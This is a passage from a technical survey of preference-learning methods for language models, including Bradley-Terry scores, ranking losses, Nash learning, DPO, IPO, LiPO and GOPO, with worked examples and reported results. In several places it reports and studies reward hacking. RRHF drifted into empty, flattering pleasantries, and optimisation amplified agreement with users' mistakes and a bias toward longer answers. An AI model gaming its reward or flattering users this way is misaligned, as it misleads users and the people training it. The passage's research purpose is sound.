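In the earlier example, 20% of answers agree with a user's mistake and all of them outscore every correction, so best-of-4 raises agreement to 59% and best-of-16 to 97%. Since $U$ in the formula is at most 1, best-of-16 can make a behaviour at most 16 times as common. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% therefore cannot exceed 1.6%.

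Training on percentiles does not remove the bias either, and for a small bias it can be worse than training on scores. Suppose all agreeing answers have the same score and all corrections share a lower one. Each agreeing answer beats 80% of the reference policy's answers and ties with 20%, so its percentile is 0.9, counting a tie as half a win. Each correction loses to 20% and ties with 80%, so its percentile is 0.4. The percentiles differ by 0.5 however large or small the gap between the scores. At β = 0.1, training on percentiles raises agreement from 20% to 97%. Training on scores raises it to 99.98% if the gap is one point, but only to 22% if the gap is a hundredth of a point.

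When the reward model puts two responses in the wrong order but their scores differ only slightly, replacing the scores with ranks can turn a nearly harmless error into a serious one.

### The case for measuring intensity

Whitfill and Slocum agree with advocates of ranking that the gaps in Bradley-Terry scores are poor measures of importance. But unlike them, they want developers to collect *cardinal* feedback, which records how much better one answer is, instead of *ordinal* feedback, which records only which one is better.

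No algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can always choose the model that its developer would most prefer. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

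The theorem matters only if training has to sacrifice performance on some prompts to improve it on others, since a model that gave the best answer to every prompt would suit both developers. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell during training, but the loss on 27 of the 100 validation examples ended higher than it began.

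The proof also assumes that labels contain no random errors. If they did, how often people choose an answer could indicate how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency doesn't measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same large gap in score.

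To measure importance directly, the researchers asked labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with the other. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and reported that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing the better answer. The researchers divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. One pair with a high price, 6.34, consisted of a full answer about data structures and a bare error message, while a pair priced at 0.13 consisted of two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family".

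A model trained on these prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. This shows that the prices are not just noise, but the comparison favours the first model because it was trained to predict prices. The researchers also found that the prices were more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That evidence is weak because Bradley-Terry describes repeated judgements of one pair, while the distribution pooled judgements of many pairs.

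Three further experiments compared DPO with a version that fits score gaps to prices:

- In 401 small tests, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favoured the model that the labeller preferred 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for DPO.
- With a reward model standing in for the true reward, training on the size of each gap produced 50% more reward than training on its sign. The gaps in this test were exact, which human prices would not be.
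- On the real prices, the two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When pairs counted in proportion to their price, the cardinal version led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on matters of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's, it won 5.9% of comparisons to DPO's 3.8%.

In the last experiment, the cardinal version gained on important cases and lost on stylistic ones, as its designers intended. Ranking within each prompt instead gives the best answer to every prompt the same advantage, whether it avoids a dangerous error or a misplaced comma. If the learned score gaps carry little information about importance, discarding them loses little. Supporters of the two approaches agree that the usual gaps are flawed, but disagree about whether people can supply better ones. The prices people give for imaginary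 purchases may be inaccurate, and labellers could still put a higher price on flattering answers.

### How much value comparisons can lose

Whitfill and Slocum show that ordinal data can lead to the wrong choice, but not how costly the mistake can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the cost when users differ in what they value. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio

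$$\frac{\text{highest achievable average value}}{\text{average value under the trained policy}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that in the worst case users get a fifth of what they could have had. Each user's values $u$ lie between 0 and 1, and each user prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,(u(a)-u(b)))$. The number $\kappa$ measures how consistently users choose what they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.)

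If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible answers. The bound is 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$, 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$ and 5.0 for $\kappa = 10$. It holds even with unlimited data.

The proof uses an example with one valuable answer among many mediocre ones. With $\kappa = 5$, suppose 4.8% of users value the special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.02. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits users 50/50 and the data don't show which answer is special. Yet its average value is 0.048, compared with 0.019 for the others. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as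 preferences grow stronger, so a preference fifty times as strong shifts the choice probability by less than fifty times as much.

RLHF can do much worse than this bound. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$ and at most of order $\kappa^2$. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. The example that shows this has three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Nearly all the comparisons are against $c$, but the reference policy almost never gives $c$, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. Most users like $c$ best and value $a$ a little, while a tiny minority values only $b$. The scores of $a$ and $b$ depend almost entirely on how often each beats $c$. The minority's votes can give $b$ a slight lead in those comparisons, so RLHF trains the policy to give $b$, although most users prefer $a$ to $b$ and $a$'s average value is exponentially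 higher.

This is an order error, so ranking the learned scores would preserve it, but asking users to compare $a$ with $b$ directly would reveal it. The example requires the compared answers to be very different from the reference policy's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can still be exponential when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

### Objectives built on win probabilities

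Some methods avoid giving each answer its own score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a *preference model*, which reads two answers together and estimates $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

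RLHF can be framed as a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. A KL penalty on both players makes the equilibrium unique.

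Voting theorists already knew the solution without the penalty as a *maximal lottery*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves the connection. If one answer beats each of the others by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it, which fitted scores do not guarantee. In the earlier example of raters split 60/40, adding answer C put B ahead of A in the fitted scores, but the maximal lottery would still always choose A, because 60% of raters preferred A to each of the others.

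#### Cyclic preferences

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give this example:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second choice | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third choice | Green | Blue | Red |

If two of three voters prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, no set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because red would have to score higher than itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this restriction a decisive disadvantage of models based on scores. The best-fitting scores here are all equal, so chance differences in the data or training will put one colour slightly ahead, and strong optimisation will then produce that colour every time.

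The maximal lottery answers with each colour a third of the time. A policy that always answers red loses two votes to one against a policy that always answers green, but the even mixture ties with every opponent. Maximising the win rate against a fixed opponent would not produce this mixture. If the reference policy always answered red, the best reply would be to always answer green, which loses to blue.

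Munos and colleagues show that the mixture also changes smoothly with the population. In their example, three types of people have preferences that form a cycle. If the first type makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, the equilibrium gives two of the answers 33.8% of the time each and the third 32.3%. RLHF without a KL penalty gives only the first answer. When the first type grows to 34.3%, the equilibrium barely moves, but RLHF switches entirely to the second answer.

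Whether a mixture is desirable depends on the question. It represents a divided public better than one arbitrary answer does, but each user receives only one answer, chosen at random. A mixture arises only when the group's preferences are cyclic. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the maximal lottery gives that answer every time, just as score maximisation does. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but a group can have them even if none of its members does.

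#### Guarantees and evidence

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, with or without a KL limit. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. Its own average value therefore cannot be much lower, because win rates limit how far apart two policies' average values can be. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so RLHF may still do better on a particular problem. The guarantee also assumes an accurate preference model and exact optimisation.

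In practice, Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient in which the reward for an answer is its estimated probability of beating an opponent's answer, minus one half. Their best version played against a mixture of the current and reference policies. On a summarisation task, a larger language model acting as judge preferred this version to an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. A version that played against itself was preferred to the baseline only 48.9% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the methods, because the two relied on different learned preference models.

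A win probability, unlike an order, distinguishes a narrow preference from an overwhelming one. It cannot exceed 1, whereas a score gap can, so overwhelming preferences have limited influence. The limit softens a bias among raters but does not reverse it. Suppose raters have a 70% chance of preferring any response that agrees with a user's mistake to any response that corrects it, and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time. With a KL weight of 0.1, the Nash policy agrees 65% of the time and the RLHF solution 99.9%. With a weight of 0.02, the Nash policy agrees 99.98% of the time, and with no KL penalty it always agrees.

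## Training directly on ordered answers

Nash learning does not need a score for each answer, but it still trains the policy in a reinforcement learning loop. In 2023 several groups introduced methods without that loop. These methods treat the policy's own probabilities as scores and adjust them to make the better answers in a dataset more probable than the worse ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* calls several of them "direct alignment algorithms". Methods without the loop can still rely on scores, because a reward model often ranks the answers, and the policy's probabilities can themselves amount to a reward model.

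### Ranking answers by likelihood

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, $p_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x)/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length. With $r_i$ for the reward model's score, their loss is

$$\sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

A pair of answers adds to the loss only while the lower-scoring answer has the higher average log-probability. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the highest-scoring answer. The reward model's scores affect the loss only through their order.

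Training on ordered answers did not prevent reward hacking. In most runs the researchers collected all the answers before training. When they instead had the model write new answers as it trained, its average reward rose from about −1.0 to 0.34, and it began to produce friendly, empty replies that thanked the user and offered more help. The reward model evidently ranked these replies above useful answers, so the model learned to write them even though the loss used only the order. Adding a KL penalty lowered the average reward to −0.86 and made the replies sensible again.

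Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the log-probability of the whole answer and added a margin $\delta$:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x).$$

With $\delta = 1$, the pair stops contributing to the loss once the preferred answer is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the other. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, raises the probability of a target answer to keep the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. One version trains directly on human comparisons, so it needs no reward model. Another samples eight answers from the fine-tuned model and ranks them with a second model. A ranker given two summaries together matched human choices 73.2% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a reward model that scored them separately.

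Both losses split a list into pairs. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (PRO), fitted the whole list at once. For answers ranked from 1 to $n$, the main part of the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}.$$

Each term is the log-probability of picking the best answer from those that remain. This is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to lists. Song and colleagues noted that a loss based on order alone penalises a close runner-up and a terrible answer in the same way, so they offered the option of dividing each answer's $p_i$ by a temperature equal to the reciprocal of the reward model's score gap. With this option, larger gaps bring stronger penalties, so PRO again depends on the size of the scores.

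### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

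Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so it cancels. Substituting this expression into the reward model's training loss gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ replaces the reward model's output, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the *implicit reward*. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. The language model could degenerate without this weight, which starts at one half, approaches 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the dispreferred answer, and approaches 0 when it is much higher for the preferred one.

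DPO therefore still relies on a score. Its data record only which answer raters preferred, but the policy learns Bradley-Terry score gaps from them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, DPO gives the same result as exact RLHF. In the earlier example, where raters choose agreement with a user's mistake 73% of the time and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, both methods raise agreement to 99.98% at β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO's implicit reward can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, including biased ones, up to a constant for each prompt.

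### A bounded target

Datasets usually compare any two answers only once, so the observed preference is 100% and the Bradley-Terry reward gap that fits it is infinite. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever β is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that a separately trained reward model restrains this tendency, and that DPO, which lacks one, may converge on always giving the same answer.

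Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy in 2023. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer against the other by $e^5 \approx 148$. Increasing the odds further raises the loss. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, the average loss is lowest when that answer's log-odds have moved by $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$. In the example with 73% of raters, IPO raises agreement from 20% to about 72%.

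*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the reward that IPO implicitly maximises, which is the average probability that an answer beats one drawn from the reference policy. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. If raters never disagreed, it would equal the answer's percentile, so IPO has the same strengths and limits as training on percentiles. This average is also a Borda count, so it can misorder answers when raters disagree. IPO is also connected to Nash learning. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a result that minimising the IPO loss on fresh comparisons, instead of a fixed dataset, is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play.

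### Learning to rank

Ordering documents for a search query is a similar problem with a longer history. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied losses from that field to language models, with the prompt as the query, the answers as documents and DPO's implicit reward as the score $s_i$. They objected that most existing methods ignore how good each answer is. These methods treat three answers with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like three with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

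Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, weights each pair:

$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is an answer's quality label and $\tau_i$ is its rank under the policy's current scores. A pair gets more weight if its labels are far apart or if swapping the two answers would change the top of the list.

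Suppose the correct order of three answers is A, B, C, but the policy's scores are 0, 1 and −1, which puts B first. The table shows how strongly one training step pushes each score under the ranking part of each loss.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| DPO on all three pairs | +1.00 | −0.61 | −0.39 |
| PRO | +0.76 | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| LiPO-λ, labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | +0.189 | −0.130 | −0.059 |
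| LiPO-λ, labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | +0.003 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

PRO's figures come from the exponentials of the scores for A, B and C, which are 1, 2.72 and 0.37 and sum to 4.09. The model picks A first with probability 1/4.09 = 0.24, so A rises by 0.76. B falls by 0.67, the probability that the model picks it first, and rises by 0.12 because the model isn't yet certain to pick B over C. RRHF leaves C unchanged because it is already in last place. LiPO-λ pushes A up more than 50 times as hard when the labels are far apart as when they are nearly equal.

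LiPO-λ therefore depends on the size of its labels as well as their order, a dependence that ranking is meant to avoid. The labels are at least bounded, because each is an answer's average probability of beating the others in the list, as estimated by a model trained on human comparisons. If that model favours long answers, long answers will get higher labels.

In tests with eight answers per prompt, a language model judged the policies' answers against target answers from the dataset. On summaries, DPO and the list-wise loss that PRO uses both won 67.1% of comparisons, and LiPO-λ won 68.3%. On dialogue, DPO won 44.8%, the list-wise loss 43.3% and LiPO-λ 47.9%. Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for the list-wise loss. Fitting the whole list did not help by itself, so LiPO-λ's gain seems to come from its weights.

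The researchers also tried lists of three answers for which people had supplied only ranks. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and DPO 25.5%, a difference of only two or three of the 155 validation prompts.

Despite its name, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) uses the gaps between scores in training. It trains on a smooth approximation of a standard measure of search quality, which weights each answer by $2^{\psi} - 1$, where $\psi$ comes from a reward model.

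### Ranked choices

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives training losses from statistical models of consumer choice. An evaluator sees several answers and picks the best one, or the best few in order, and each model of how people choose implies a training loss. The Bradley-Terry model, applied to choices between two answers, gives the DPO loss. The Mallows-RMJ model instead assumes that people pick the better of two answers with a fixed probability, however much better it is.

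For a pair of answers, DPO weights a training step by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. This alternative uses $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ with the same argument, times a factor that depends on the prompt. If the implicit reward puts the rejected answer 4 points ahead, DPO's weight is 0.98 and the alternative's is 0.02 before the prompt factor. Random labelling mistakes therefore have little effect when the implicit reward strongly favours the rejected answer. This doesn't protect against a systematic bias, because the policy learns the bias from many consistent labels and its implicit reward soon agrees with them.

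Tang and Feng trained Llama 3 8B with many direct methods and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 models on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| RRHF | 25.4% | 31.0% | 27.1% |
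| IPO | 33.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

With Llama as the starting model, the new method's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks from 12.8 points to 0.7 after adjusting for length, so most of the improvement came with longer answers. On the same length-controlled measure, DPO led by 58.0% to 55.6% with Gemma 2 9B, while the new method led by 29.6% to 23.3% with Mistral 7B.

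The order in these experiments came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so the trained policies can inherit that reward model's tendency to side with users' wrong suggestions.

### Overoptimisation and length

With direct methods, quality can still peak and then decline, even though there is no separate proxy score that could rise while quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC on summarisation, with seven values of β and three sizes of the Pythia language model. GPT-4 compared the generated summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With small values of β, results were best after a quarter of the data and got worse with further training.

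The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than the other two methods did, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The bounded target seems to work as intended, at least on this task.

A small length bias in the preference data can grow during training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answers are about 5% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the dataset. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the trained policy's own answers. A check on held-out comparisons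 would therefore have missed the bias, as it can with a separate reward model.

Park and colleagues corrected for this by adding $\alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, which is equivalent to subtracting $\alpha$ from the reward for each token. Training then puts less weight on pairs where the longer answer won and more on pairs where the shorter one did. Compared with ordinary DPO runs that produced answers of similar length, the win rate improved by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. But the later scaling study found that this correction did not stop overoptimisation, so length is only one of the features that DPO exploits.

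Some of the problem may lie in the loss itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO training is sensitive to length, and introduces a modified version of DPO that shortened answers by 10% to 40%. The source of the answers also matters. When Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used SLiC-HF to train a model directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, its summaries kept getting longer. The length stabilised when they trained on ranked samples from the model they had started with.

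Formatting is a more recent example. It increased in Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 during the preference stage, and all three used DPO in that stage.

### Where the probability goes

These losses compare two answers, so they can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers them to 5% and 0.1%. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.52, although the preferred answer is now half as likely. The two answers have lost about 15 percentage points of probability, which have gone to answers outside the comparison.

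Preferred answers do lose probability in practice. According to the scaling study, this is partly to be expected, because developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first, so any movement away from that policy tends to make them less likely. In the study's experiments, the win rate first rose as these answers became less likely, and fell only after they had lost more probability.

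The danger is that training can move probability to answers outside the data. The same study gives an example with three possible answers, where one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever these two answers are equally likely relative to the reference model. A policy that splits its answers evenly between them meets this condition, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which no rater has seen. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In RLHF, the reward model would at least score such answers once the policy began to produce them. RRHF, PRO and the original SLiC-HF also include a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of a good answer.

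Even the two answers in a training pair may stay in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for IPO when the rejected answer is too much more likely than the preferred one under the reference policy. Suppose the rejected answer starts out $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely, and the target is to shift the log-ratio by 5 towards the preferred answer. A policy with zero loss still makes the rejected answer $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely. The probabilities of answers of different lengths can easily differ this much.

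Yuan and colleagues measured how often a policy's average log-probability per token was higher for the answer that people preferred. The rate was 45% for Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and rose to 46% after further training with PPO and 62% with RRHF. The reward model used to train both scored the preferred answer higher 68% of the time. Yet in human comparisons, RRHF's answers beat PPO's 27 times, lost 25 times and tied 48 times. A policy can write good answers without ranking other models' answers well. The scaling study likewise found no link between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate among models of the same size.

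### DPO and PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO, and matched or outperformed PPO in summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In Song and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, a reward model not used in training scored DPO's answers at 52.8 out of 100, RLHF's at 48.9 and those from supervised fine-tuning alone at 48.8. RLHF may have gained only 0.1 points over fine-tuning because it was badly tuned.

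SLiC-HF's advantage over PPO is also uncertain. Human raters preferred its summaries to those of an earlier PPO model by 66% to 34% when a pairwise ranker ordered the training samples. When an ordinary reward model ordered them instead, the split was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were also slightly longer, and at equal length the two methods performed similarly.

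The developers of direct methods ran all these comparisons, and PPO is hard to tune well. Tang and Feng's 2025 comparison covers nine existing direct methods but not PPO. Recipes such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 use DPO for preferences and then reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers.

PPO differs from DPO in its loss and in training on answers written by the current policy. RRHF's experiments isolate the effect of the answer source by keeping the ranking loss and changing where the answers come from. RRHF reached an average reward of about −1.03 with a fixed set of answers, the same as PPO, and −0.86 with fresh answers from the current policy and a KL penalty. The same reward model guided training and gave these scores, so the higher reward shows better optimisation but not necessarily better answers. Without the penalty, training on fresh answers led RRHF to produce empty pleasantries.

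## Using ranks inside policy-gradient training

A developer who distrusts the gaps between scores can still train on fresh answers from the current policy by keeping the reinforcement learning loop and changing only the advantages. The policy samples a group of answers to each prompt, and a reward model or judge evaluates them. The update then uses each answer's rank, or the share of other answers it beats, instead of its score.

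### Ranks as advantages

Choi and colleagues' Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) replaces GRPO's advantages with rank-based ones, evenly spaced from 2 for the best answer in a group to −2 for the worst. It keeps GRPO's sampling, clipping and KL penalty. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 10, their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 3.54.

| Score | GRPO | GOPO | GOPO divided by its standard deviation |
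|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | −2.00 | −1.34 |
| 2 | −0.57 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.34 |

As in the earlier example of an inflated top score, GRPO discourages the second-best answer and GOPO encourages it. GOPO also encourages the suspect top answer more strongly than GRPO does. It encourages that answer less than GRPO only in the last column, which puts the two methods on the same scale by dividing the rank advantages by their standard deviation of 1.49.

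### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, chatting and following instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers in most runs. GPT-5 then compared the two methods' answers after equal numbers of training steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the answer that won a majority of them won the comparison.

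The table shows GOPO's win rates against GRPO. The averages cover every checkpoint and three sampling temperatures, which control how random the policy's answers are.

| Policy and task | Average | Range | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1.7B, chat | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.52 |
| 4B, summaries | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4B, chat | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.54 |
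| 8B, summaries | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.56 |
| 8B, chat | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.57 |

GOPO's lead is small but fairly consistent. For the 4B model's summaries, it was largest after 30% of training, at about 0.59, and had disappeared by 80%. A method that learned faster but finished no better would produce this pattern, although the 8B model's chat results moved in the opposite direction.

The average reward on new prompts also rose faster with GOPO, which matched GRPO's best average in roughly half the steps. On summaries, for example, GOPO reached that level after 250 of 500 steps with the 1.7B model and 100 of 200 with the 8B model.

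The IFEval benchmark tests instruction following by using a program to check explicit constraints, such as a ban on commas. GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training at every temperature. This is better evidence of quality than a reward model's score, because it doesn't depend on a reward model's or GPT-5's judgment.

None of these experiments measured a named bias such as length, flattery or formatting. The closest evidence is a few paired examples. In one, someone posting about dieting mentions still drinking coffee, but the GRPO model's summary describes them as avoiding caffeine. These examples illustrate a kind of error but don't show how often either method makes it.

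### Larger steps

Part of GOPO's speed may come from the size of its updates. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the sampling noise in an update has an average squared length proportional to the group's mean squared advantage. For GRPO, this mean is always 1. For GOPO it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{4\,(G+1)}{3\,(G-1)}.$$

With eight answers the value is about 1.7, so the noise is about 1.3 times as long. With two answers the value is 4. GRPO's advantages are then 1 and −1 and GOPO's are 2 and −2, so any difference in the two methods' results must come from this factor of two.

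Larger advantages also weaken the KL penalty, just as larger scores do. If a developer multiplies every advantage by $c$ and leaves the KL weight β unchanged, the change acts like multiplying the learning rate by $c$ and dividing β by $c$. At $c = 1.3$, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.077. Common optimisers such as Adam adjust their steps to the recent size of the gradient, which would cancel much of the increase in learning rate but not the weakening of the KL penalty.

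Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO's KL divergence rises more steeply than GRPO's. They trained the larger models until GOPO's divergence reached the level that the 1.7B model had reached after 500 steps. GRPO's divergence was lower at the same step, so a comparison at equal steps favours the method whose policy changes faster. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, or scaling GOPO's advantages to a standard deviation of 1, would separate the effect of ranks from that of step size.

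GOPO's higher proxy reward does not show that it is less biased either. If a reward model overrates some feature, a policy that raises its score twice as fast may also acquire the feature twice as fast. It is more useful to compare policies with equal proxy rewards. If ranks steered the policy away from the reward model's errors, GOPO's answers should be clearly better than GRPO's at the same score. Choi and colleagues report five such comparisons, each between GRPO's final policy and the earlier GOPO policy that matched its best reward on new prompts. GPT-5 preferred GOPO's answers 50% to 53% of the time. This near-equal quality suggests that GOPO mostly changes the policy in the same way as GRPO, but faster.

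### How much of a bias ranks remove

A calculation shows how much protection to expect. Suppose a very large group of answers has normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1. A fifth of the answers contain a list, and these are no better or worse on average than the rest. The reward model scores quality correctly except that it adds a bonus $b$ to every list. With $p = 0.2$, the average advantage of the answers with lists is

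$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{(1-p)\,b}{\sqrt{1+p(1-p)\,b^2}}, \qquad \text{GOPO: } 4\,(1-p)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt2}\right)-\frac12\right].$$

Here $\Phi(b/\sqrt2)$ is the probability that a random answer with a list outscores a random answer without one. Without the bonus, both averages would be zero.

| Bonus, in standard deviations of quality | GRPO | Ranks with GRPO's scale | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
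| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 1.60 |

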